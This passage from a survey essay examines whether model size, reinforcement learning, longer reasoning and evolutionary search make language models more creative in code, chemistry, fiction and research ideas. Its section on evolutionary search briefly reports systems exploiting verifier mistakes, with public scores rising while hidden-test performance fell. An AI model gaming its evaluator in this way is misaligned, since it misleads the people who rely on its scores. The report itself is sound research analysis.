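A program scores 1 for quality if it passes the tests at the first attempt and 0 if it doesn't. Novelty is its distance from earlier programs, which are the source programs in the combination set and the unrestricted solution in the exploration set:

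novelty = (1 − similarity of structure and meaning) + (1 − share of four-character strings in common)

creativity = average of quality × novelty

Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones wrote more correct programs, but novelty fell or levelled off. The creativity score still rose, mainly because correctness improved. *CreativeBench* suggests that larger models fit common patterns in their training data more closely and so give more standard solutions.

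The decline in novelty is hard to interpret because average novelty includes programs that failed. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model imply that its correct programs in the exploration set had a novelty of about 0.36, compared with 0.47 for all its programs. Some of the decline on exploration could therefore come from larger models writing fewer wrong programs. But in the combination set, the same model's correct programs were more novel than its average (about 1.82 compared with 1.56), so fewer wrong programs can't be the whole explanation.

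Correctness and novelty can also rise together. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 36% of the combination problems, compared with 9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and its programs were slightly more novel. It solved 24% of the exploration problems, compared with 4% for Qwen2.5, and its novelty was about a third higher. Google does not publish the model's size, so we can't tell whether parameter count explains the difference.

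The conclusion that scaling helps combination more than exploration is based partly on Gemini 3 Pro, which did better on combination and slightly worse on exploration, but the sizes of the products compared are unknown. The suggested explanation is that a larger model can connect ideas from more fields, while exploration requires moving away from the most common solutions, and scaling may strengthen the tendency toward them.

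Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, have a reasoning mode that can be switched on and off. Switching it on clearly improved exploration but hardly affected combination. Since the parameters stayed the same, the improvement came from inference compute. Reasoning probably helped exploration more because working around a list of bans benefits from systematic search, while merging two fields depends more on knowing both.

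In the combination set, however, the original idea came from GPT-4.1, which had already selected what to combine and written a problem that called for it. The tested model only had to make the combination work, which is still a useful skill.

### Molecules

The strongest evidence that larger models can be less creative comes from chemistry. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for molecules with a given property, using one-line prompts such as "The molecule can pass through the blood-brain barrier." Each model produced five batches of 100 molecules per task, and software predicted whether each molecule had the property.

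Their strictest measure is the share of generated molecules that meet the requirement, are absent from a reference list and do not repeat another molecule in the batch. On four fairly easy tasks, this share averaged 0.556 for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 0.205 for the version with 70 billion. For Llama 3.1 it fell from 0.394 to 0.126.

The table compares these averages with results on a harder task, in which the molecule's logP had to be within 1 of a target of 3. LogP measures how strongly a molecule prefers oil to water.

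| Model | Task | Meets the requirement | Distinct, among valid molecules | Successful, new and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Four easy tasks | 72% | 81% | 56% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Four easy tasks | 98% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Four easy tasks | 76% | 58% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Four easy tasks | 97% | 15% | 13% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | LogP near 3 | 22% | 81% | 21% |
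| Llama 3, 70 billion | LogP near 3 | 58% | 83% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | LogP near 3 | 14% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | LogP near 3 | 68% | 63% | 36% |

The larger models did worse than the smaller ones on the easy tasks because they kept generating the same molecules. When asked for molecules that are easy to synthesise, the larger Llama 3.1 model succeeded every time, but only about 6% of its molecules were distinct. It did not copy known molecules more often than the smaller one. At both sizes, about 99% of valid molecules were missing from the reference list. This is a weak test of novelty because the list consists mainly of a collection of 250,000 molecules, and a well-known compound missing from it would count as new.

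On the logP task the order reversed, and the larger models did better. The small models usually failed, so the larger models' higher success rate mattered more, and the larger models also produced at least as much variety. Other logP targets gave mixed results. The strict measure is roughly the success rate multiplied by the share of distinct answers, so a larger model gains most where smaller ones usually fail. Research problems are more like those cases than like the four easy tasks.

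The hardest tasks were to generate molecules that bind to a particular protein, which is closer to real drug discovery. All four Llama models had success rates below 4%, so size made almost no practical difference. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 did better on one protein, at 15%. When Tao and colleagues showed it ten molecules known to bind, its success rate rose to 54%, but the share of molecules that were successful, new and distinct rose only to 19%, because most of the extra successes were repeats or already known.

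Sampling temperature may explain part of the drop on the easy tasks. Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and both model sizes ran at the same setting. Raising it for the small Llama 3 model increased variety without reducing success, up to a point. Tao and colleagues did not try this on the larger models, which may need a higher temperature. A chemist could also try to reduce repetition by telling the model which molecules it had already suggested. The experiment shows that larger models repeat answers more often when given the same short question 100 times, but it does not show that they are capable of fewer different answers.

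### Stories and the cost of post-training

The molecule study cannot separate the effect of size from that of post-training. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, tested base models and their post-trained versions on short stories from *The New Yorker* and a collection by professional writers in workshops. Each model was given a story up to some point and wrote the next sentence. Sui then used the model's average loss to compare how unpredictable the author's sentence and the model's own sentence were under that model. A ratio of 2 means the author's sentence had twice the average loss.

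| Model family | Parameters | Ratio for base model | Ratio after post-training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

In the results for *The New Yorker*, size made little difference to the base models, whose ratios changed by at most 0.13 within a family. Post-training usually made the models' writing more predictable, but the effect was smaller in larger models. Two other models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral Small with 24 billion, showed almost no such effect, so developers can apparently avoid it without making a model larger.

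The ratios greatly exaggerate the difference between people and models, because a model assigns high probability to its own sentences, which it generates from words it rates as probable. When Sui had a separate model score the text of four post-trained models, the ratios fell to between 1.02 and 1.16. On a second, more reliable measure, the models' sentences were easier to predict from the story so far than the human authors' were. In a further test, this difference was larger for fiction than for news or student essays.

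Sui found that more surprising sentences received higher quality scores from an automatic judge, but the correlations averaged only 0.07 to 0.11, and there was practically no relationship for sentences by *New Yorker* writers. The study is therefore better evidence about how post-training affects a model's range than about creativity.

Larger models lost less range in stories but repeated themselves more in chemistry. This may be because each story test gave the model a different long text to continue, while the molecule prompt never changed. If a model gives its most common answer to a short prompt 40% of the time, about 40 of 100 answers will be identical. Raising the temperature does not always reduce this repetition. When Sui raised it from 1.0 to 1.5, three of four small models remained nearly as predictable, and the fourth became incoherent.

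### Why broader benchmarks disagree

Two benchmarks that cover several kinds of task reach different conclusions about the effect of model size. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks in creative writing, mathematics, programming and divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas, such as unusual uses for a bottle. It averaged the results into scores for quality, novelty and diversity, and concluded that models people can run on their own hardware improve with size.

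He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, tested models on factual questions, programming, stories and research-style ideas, and reported that larger models are not always more creative. They scored usefulness, originality and surprise. Both studies included Qwen2.5:

| Score | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, overall (0 to 1) | 0.406 | not tested | 0.453 | 0.549 |
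| Hou and colleagues, quality | 0.374 | not tested | 0.417 | 0.526 |
| Hou and colleagues, novelty | 0.398 | not tested | 0.336 | 0.490 |
| Hou and colleagues, diversity | 0.445 | not tested | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| He and colleagues, combined (0 to 100) | 31.9 | 35.0 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| He and colleagues, recalculated without the confidence measure | 33 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. On factual questions and programming, He and colleagues measured surprise by asking the model how confident it was in each answer, and counted a correct answer as more surprising if the model was less confident. Larger models tend to be more confident when they are right, so this measure lowers their scores as they become more competent. On factual questions, the usefulness of Qwen2.5's answers rose from 52.8 to 75.5 between the smallest and largest models in the table, while surprise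 fell from 19.5 to 6.7. If surprise is left out of those two tasks, creativity scores rise slowly and steadily above 14 billion parameters instead of staying flat.

The story task is an exception to the pattern of rising quality and falling novelty. An automatic judge rated the largest Qwen2.5 model's stories more original than the smallest model's (66 against 53) but less useful (45 against 53), where a useful story is coherent and suits the prompt. Judges of this kind are unreliable, so the story scores deserve less weight than the programming results.

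Hou and colleagues' results are also less consistent than their summary suggests. OLMo 2 scored 0.462 with 7 billion parameters and 0.451 with 13 billion. Qwen2.5's novelty score fell at 32 billion before rising at 72 billion. Most results come from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

"Diversity" also means different things in different studies. Tao and colleagues asked a model the same question many times and counted repeated answers. One of the diversity measures in *CreativityPrism* is how unrelated the words are within a single list. A model that gave the same list of unrelated words every time would score well on the *CreativityPrism* measure and very badly on Tao's. So the findings that diversity rose with size in Qwen2.5 and fell in Llama don't contradict each other.

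Results also depend on how a benchmark combines its scores. *CreativeBench* multiplies quality by novelty, so when most answers are wrong, a model raises its score far more by getting more of them right than by making them more novel. He and colleagues take an average, so a loss of surprise can cancel a gain in correctness. Neither method is wrong, since the right balance depends on the use. Someone who needs one working solution mostly needs a high success rate, while someone looking for 50 drug candidates to test also needs them to differ.

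Differences in training can affect scores more than differences in size. In the tests by He and colleagues, QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before answering, scored 54.3, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 35.4. That 18.9-point gap is more than five times the gap between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

### Text that is not in the training data

None of these benchmarks compares a model's outputs with all of its training data. In *Evaluating n-gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), Merrill, Smith and Elazar did this for Pythia, a family of small open models trained on a public collection of text. They searched that collection for every sequence of tokens the models had generated. Larger models produced fewer new sequences. For sequences longer than four tokens, the models' text was also less novel than text written by people.

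This agrees with the experiments on image models, in which a larger model with the same data came closer to copying. But the Pythia models are very small by today's standards, and sequences of words are a poor guide to ideas, because a model can express an old idea in a new sentence or a new idea in familiar phrases. A mathematician announcing a major theorem would probably use many phrases that have appeared in thousands of papers.

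Hou and colleagues include a similar measure, which compares generated text with the part of the training data that researchers can trace. They warn that such measures may unfairly favor newer models. A model trained on more recent text can more easily produce wording that is missing from an older collection, even if it copied that wording from its training data.

### Newer models and human scores

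Comparisons between generations of models are more recent but mix size with everything else that developers changed. Hou and colleagues found that scores rose with release date. The gap between companies' leading models and the ones people can run themselves was largest in mathematics and programming, and there was no significant gap in divergent thinking. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 in divergent thinking and 0.68 in mathematics and programming, while Mistral's much older 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.68 and 0.32. Hou and colleagues suggest that companies train heavily for reasoning and writing but hardly at all for divergent thinking.

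A newer version isn't always more creative, either. On the easy tasks, Llama 3.1 produced fewer molecules that were successful, new and distinct than Llama 3 of the same size.

The most common test of divergent thinking across model generations is the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Software then measures how far apart their meanings are. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, published by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues in January 2026, compared language models with 100,000 people. The best models scored higher than the average person, but the average score of the more creative half of the people was higher than any model's.

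In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?* (2025), Haase, Hanel and Pokutta gave 14 models this task and another that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. On the uses task, every model beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers were as good as the top tenth of human answers. All the models they tested are now old, so the result describes a pause in 2024 and early 2025 rather than a lasting limit.

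### Similar answers from different models

Homogeneity matters more for science than for most uses of AI, because a thousand laboratories that receive the same hypothesis from a model may all test it and leave other ideas untried. Someone who asks for a story is unaffected if thousands of others receive a similar one.

Using several companies' models may not help much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. If each suggestion has a 10% chance of being right, ten independent suggestions have a 65% chance of including at least one right answer. If the ten are really two ideas in different words, the chance is only 19%.

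Using the models can also make people's work more alike. Sui cites earlier research in which help from a model made individual work look more creative but made a group's work less varied. The same could happen in a research field if most scientists took their starting ideas from a few similar models.

Larger models could make this better or worse. They can draw on more knowledge, but the molecule study suggests that they may also repeat one answer more often. Separating these effects would require many samples from base and post-trained models of several sizes, and a check of whether different model families give the same answers. None of the size comparisons above did all of this.

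### What word tests can show about science

Divergent-thinking tests are cheap to run and let researchers compare models directly with people, but they leave out most of what makes a scientific idea good. A list of unrelated words such as "volcano", "spoon" and "jealousy" can score well without explaining anything. A useful hypothesis may connect two things that already seem closely related, such as two proteins in the same cell.

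Models that do well at divergent thinking don't reliably do well elsewhere. Hou and colleagues found that scores from different domains were only weakly related, and that even measures of novelty often gave conflicting results. Models that wrote more surprising stories tended to be slightly worse at finding programs that differed from known solutions, with a correlation of −0.25. They conclude that novelty is not a single ability, because it depends on what an output is compared with. Their benchmark leaves out scientific discovery because there is no good automatic test for it.

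In the molecule study's protein tasks, the models suggested a wide range of valid molecules, but the software predicted that almost none of them would bind. The models would have scored highly on a creativity test that rewarded only variety and novelty, yet their suggestions would have been nearly useless to a chemist because the models didn't know enough about how molecules fit particular proteins.

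## What reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and search add

Companies can also improve a model without adding parameters, by training it further with reinforcement learning, letting it reason for longer, or running it many times and keeping the best result. New models often combine all three with greater size, so people may credit size with a gain that came from these methods.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

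This kind of training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known answer. In a common method called GRPO, each problem goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of solutions, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
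4. The program adjusts the parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If none are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often with hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would produce at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16.

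The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes symbolic verifiers, such as proof checkers and software tests, from learned verifiers, which are models trained to score answers. Both provide the evaluation that Sutton considers missing from pure imitation, but a learned verifier can make the same mistakes as other automatic judges.

### Whether it creates new strategies

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use its existing ones more often. To test this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

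The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate within 256 attempts fell steadily.

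Both can happen if, for example, training raises a model's success rate per attempt from 30% to 90% on problem A but lowers it from 1% to 0% on problem B. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the chance of solving B within 256 attempts falls from 92% to zero.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems those models had solved, and found at least one valid solution to nearly every problem. They also found that the original model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original ones.

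Whether a solution was "already present" in a model before training is a matter of degree, because a language model can in principle produce any text. Yue and colleagues' argument depends on the original models having succeeded within a practical number of attempts. A solution that appeared once in a billion attempts before training and every time afterwards would be new for practical purposes.

In research, succeeding at least once in many attempts can matter more than succeeding on a single attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one valid proof and can discard thousands of failures. Reinforcement learning could improve a model's benchmark scores while making it less likely to find an unusual proof.

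### Problems that were out of reach

The clearest reply is *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). It used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for them, so the model could not have seen either in training.

In one set of puzzles, a program had to accept only robots whose tape contained a given colour pattern. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters tried each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times and solved none, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.02%.

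Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because none of the model's attempts earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed, but this alone also left the success rate close to zero. When they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, the model eventually learned the task. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

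This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a new skill, at least when partial credit is available. The model had 4 billion parameters throughout, but someone who saw only the versions before and after the jump might mistake the effect of training for an effect of scale. The method failed on a harder set of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little but the success rate stayed at zero.

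In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts on three mathematics tests.

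| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With teacher's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 49% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 57% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49% | 34% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35% | 37% | 41% |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B gained 14 points and Llama lost 15, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is not inevitable. The average changed by only −0.5 points, which on its own would seem to support their finding.

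With the teacher's examples, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had previously failed, but could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before. Some of the new strategies probably came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can solve more problems after training on a stronger model's solutions. In that case, a small model learns strategies that another model already had, which leaves unexplained how the other model got them.

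### Exploring, combining and changing approach

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested three kinds of generalisation based on Boden's three types of creativity. They used 40 problem generators to make mathematics problems, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 problems at a time, and tested it on problems that differed from its training in a specific way:

- *Exploratory* problems are harder versions of the training problems. For example, the model learns to count rectangles in an octagon and then has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
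- *Compositional* problems require two skills that the model learned separately.
- *Transformative* problems look familiar but need a different approach.

In one transformative problem, the task is to count the words of length *n* that can be formed from three letters when there are only *n* − 1 copies of each. The model learned from the training problems to list cases, which soon becomes unmanageable. It is much easier to count all 3^*n* words and subtract the three that use only one letter. For *n* = 5, the answer is 243 − 3 = 240.

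Sun, Cao and colleagues ran similar tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on basic simulations, such as a ball in a rotating box, then tested it on harder ones.

| Kind of generalisation | Mathematics problems | Bouncing-ball programs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Accuracy rose by 53 points on logic puzzles and 8 on geometry | 50–75% success on slightly harder problems, below 10% on the hardest |
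| Compositional | Little or no gain in most cases, 15 points at best | 60–70% success, compared with almost none before training |
| Transformative | Usually close to zero before and after training | Close to zero before and after training |

The results for combining skills differ sharply. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that a programmer can often combine two simulations by joining their code, while combining two mathematical methods may require a new line of reasoning.

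In one transformative test, reinforcement learning on ordinary matrix problems lowered the model's success rate on unusual ones by 30 points, from 70%. The only clear gain on transformative problems was 10 points, and Sun and colleagues found that the model had used its old method on easy cases where that method still worked.

These problems are transformative in a weaker sense than Boden's. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique, so a model can use it without changing any rule of mathematics. The model was also trained on one approach and then tested on problems that required another, so the tests partly measure whether it can stop using the approach it was trained on. But a model that cannot switch to a known method seems unlikely to invent a new field.

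### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more inference compute on a single answer. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models 155 open scientific questions, such as how to deliver the gene-editing tool CRISPR into particular cells. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was too similar to an earlier idea or made too little sense.

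Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 19 acceptable ideas per question without extended reasoning, and between 32 and 36 with it. The model was the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference. But the benefit soon levelled off, as OpenAI's o3 scored about 25 at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

The score measures how many different ideas a model can produce, not how good they are. To count, an idea needed a coherence rating of only 15 out of 100 from an automatic judge. *CreativeBench*, which checks whether programs work, also found that reasoning helped, but mainly with exploration rather than combination.

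### Repeated attempts

A one-in-a-thousand idea will probably turn up within 1,000 independent attempts, but someone still has to recognise it. Picking one of the 1,000 outputs at random gives, on average, a 0.1% chance of finding such an idea, the same as a single attempt.

The average cost of a success is therefore

cost per success = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / chance that one attempt succeeds

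Suppose a small model costs $0.01 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and a large model costs $0.10 and succeeds once in 100.

| Cost of one check | Small model, cost per success | Large model, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $10 | $10 |
| $1 | $1,010 | $110 |
| $1,000 | about $1,000,000 | about $100,000 |

The small model can match the large one by trying ten times as often if checks are free. But when each check is an expensive laboratory experiment, the large model cuts the cost of each success to about a tenth. Greater size is therefore most valuable in fields where ideas are hard to test, provided that it does raise the success rate.

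More attempts can't help if the success rate is zero. With up to 32 attempts, leading models of early 2025 solved nearly all the easy cases of one type of counting problem in *OMEGA*, but none of the hardest.

### Evolutionary search

Instead of starting from nothing each time, a search can build on its earlier results. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, established this approach for language models. The model usually writes a program that produces an answer, and the search repeats four steps:

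1. *Propose.* Software picks one or more earlier programs and asks the model to improve them.
2. *Test.* An evaluator runs the new program and scores the result.
3. *Keep.* The software stores programs that score well or differ from the others.
4. *Vary.* It uses the stored programs as starting points for new proposals.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

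AlphaEvolve does not change the language model's parameters during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts it with a newer system, TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's parameters to the problem it is trying to solve. TTT-Discover therefore combines search with further training.

The language model supplies the new proposals, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits their creativity to the programs and mathematics in the model's training data. The evolutionary search may contribute less than its name suggests. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 searches of 100 rounds each, run by four newer systems. The best program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting program, and most rounds contributed nothing to it.

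The models most often adjusted a number in the program. Changes to its basic structure were rarer but more likely to improve the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. A search like this is much like making many separate attempts and keeping the best, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that simpler methods can do about as well.

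The search depends on a fast verifier because every proposal needs a score. The Zarankiewicz problem is to find the largest number of ones that a grid of zeros and ones can contain without forming a forbidden pattern, and a computer can check a proposed grid automatically. If each check were a week-long laboratory experiment, a search of 100 rounds would take almost two years.

The verifier also has to be accurate, because the search will exploit its mistakes. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to rescore programs that four systems had produced for a set of programming contests. For two of the systems, a better public score did not carry over to the hidden tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, the system ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

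Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the size of the proposing model while keeping the search the same. Pelleriti and colleagues' software can rerun a saved step with a different model, so this should be feasible with an open model family. Without such an experiment, there is no good estimate of how much of AlphaEvolve's success depends on a large model.

### Searching for ideas that models rarely suggest

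A search can also aim for ideas that researchers and language models are unlikely to have. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, collected 16,068 papers about language models and reduced their methods to 273 recurring ideas. They then trained two models:

- The *coherence model* estimates whether a set of ideas could plausibly appear together in one paper.
- The *availability model* estimates whether existing researchers are likely to think of the set, based on what 39,791 authors have published.

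They scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three ideas with the formula

score = 0.3 × coherence + 0.7 × unavailability

where both quantities show how far a set is above or below average. A set that is 1 standard deviation above average in coherence and 2 in unavailability scores 1.7. A more conventional set, 2 above average in coherence and average in unavailability, scores only 0.6. Claude Opus 4.7 then turned the 300 best sets into research proposals.

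These proposals were more varied than those based on sets chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro from the same 273 ideas. Human experts rated them about as highly as those from the best competing method. Since Claude wrote all the proposals, the extra variety came from how Artiles and colleagues chose the ideas.

They also repeated the method using only papers from before 2025 and checked the results against papers from 2025. When the method selected less than 1% of the possible sets, it found those in the new papers 35.9 times as often as chance. For strictly novel sets, the best result was only 3.24 times chance. A match shows only that researchers published the idea, which may not have been good. The test is also a poor fit for the method, because sets that researchers are unlikely to think of should rarely appear in the next year's papers.

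Because the 273 ideas all came from existing papers, the method can produce only combinational creativity. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) tried to cover Boden's other two types in *Universe of Thoughts*. Their combinational procedure borrows a mechanism from a distant field, the exploratory one looks for variations on earlier answers, and the transformational one changes an assumption in the problem.

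With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the exploratory procedure did best on 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses. A language model judged the procedure against other methods, and the procedure won 32.7% of its comparisons, while the next best method won 25.5%. Win rates this low imply that nearly half of all comparisons, or more, were ties.

The other two procedures often found a useful analogy or a promising change of assumption, but the model then failed to carry it through to the final hypothesis. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani suggest that stronger reasoning would help, so a stronger model might gain more from these procedures than a weaker one.

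### How far these methods can replace size

Extra training can make up for a model's smaller size on a narrow task. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulations with several boxes, and it succeeded at least 70% of the time on the basic ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about 30% of the time. GPT-5 is almost certainly far larger, but it was not specially trained for these problems and can do many other tasks.

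Model size and the other methods can also multiply each other's effects. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the success rate, so if a larger model is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt and makes ten times as many attempts, it should produce a hundred times as many successes.

Reinforcement learning may depend even more on the starting model. If a larger model raised the initial success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the share of groups of 16 attempts with at least one right answer would rise from 1.6% to 56%. The larger model would have about 35 times as many such groups to learn from, and might master the problem while the smaller one learned almost nothing. Anyone who compared only the finished models would see a sudden new ability in the larger one, although size alone had raised the success rate to just 5%.

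## Expert ratings and trials of AI research ideas

Search and reinforcement learning work best when a program can check the answer. Most research ideas can't be checked this way, so researchers have asked experts to rate AI-generated ideas and, in a few cases, to carry them out. Hardly any of these studies compared models of different sizes.

### Ratings of ideas on paper

The first large comparison of human and AI research ideas was *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by a team at Stanford. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The AI ideas came from a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the researchers' ideas, but slightly less feasible.

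This shows that a 2024 model could write proposals that experts considered new, but not that the proposals were any good, because nobody had tried them. The team also limited the ideas to one narrow area, new ways of prompting language models, because nearly all research on AI models costs too much for a study like this. Reviewers can only judge novelty against the work they know, so they may miss an older paper with the same idea.

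### The survey of 6,749 scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses about their own research. They collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The study had four steps:

1. A model extracted the scientific puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses from each paper.
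2. Software discarded any puzzle or background that gave those hypotheses away.
3. The researchers gave the rest to 26 models from eight providers, which proposed their own hypotheses.
4. Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them.

Of about 112,000 authors invited, 6,749 (6%) took part and supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They resembled those who didn't respond in age, citations and previous use of AI, but they may still have been more curious about AI-generated ideas.

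Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst where a field has competing theories and no consensus to imitate. Respondents did not rate hypotheses from other people, so the survey can't show whether a colleague's hypotheses would have scored higher.

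Scientists' willingness to adopt an idea depended mostly on how likely it seemed to be true. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, willingness was 0.31 points higher on average. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. An idea that seemed two points more probable but two points less novel would score about 0.4 points higher on willingness.

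Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each AI hypothesis was to the scientist's own. An increase of 0.1 in similarity, where 1 means identical, went with a novelty rating about 0.3 points lower and a probability rating about 0.3 points higher. Among ideas with equal ratings, the same increase went with a 0.13-point rise in willingness to adopt. An original hypothesis could therefore score badly just because it was far from what the scientist had in mind. Training models on such ratings might teach them to make safe suggestions.

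The "negate" in the title refers to null hypotheses, which propose that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. One example is that a popular supplement does not improve memory. Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses, and every model in the survey proposed them even less often, including two systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because scientists seldom publish null results and leave most failed experiments unrecorded.

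The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for "publishable" hypotheses and journals prefer positive findings. Bao and colleagues also took the human hypotheses from finished papers, whose authors already knew their results. But if the weakness is real, it matters beyond routine hypothesis testing, because transformational creativity can begin with someone denying what a field takes for granted, as Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky did with Euclid's parallel postulate.

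The survey tests only part of creativity, because a scientist had already found a puzzle worth solving and the models just had to suggest an answer.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier Stanford study. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from either a person (19 projects) or the AI system (24). The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

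| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

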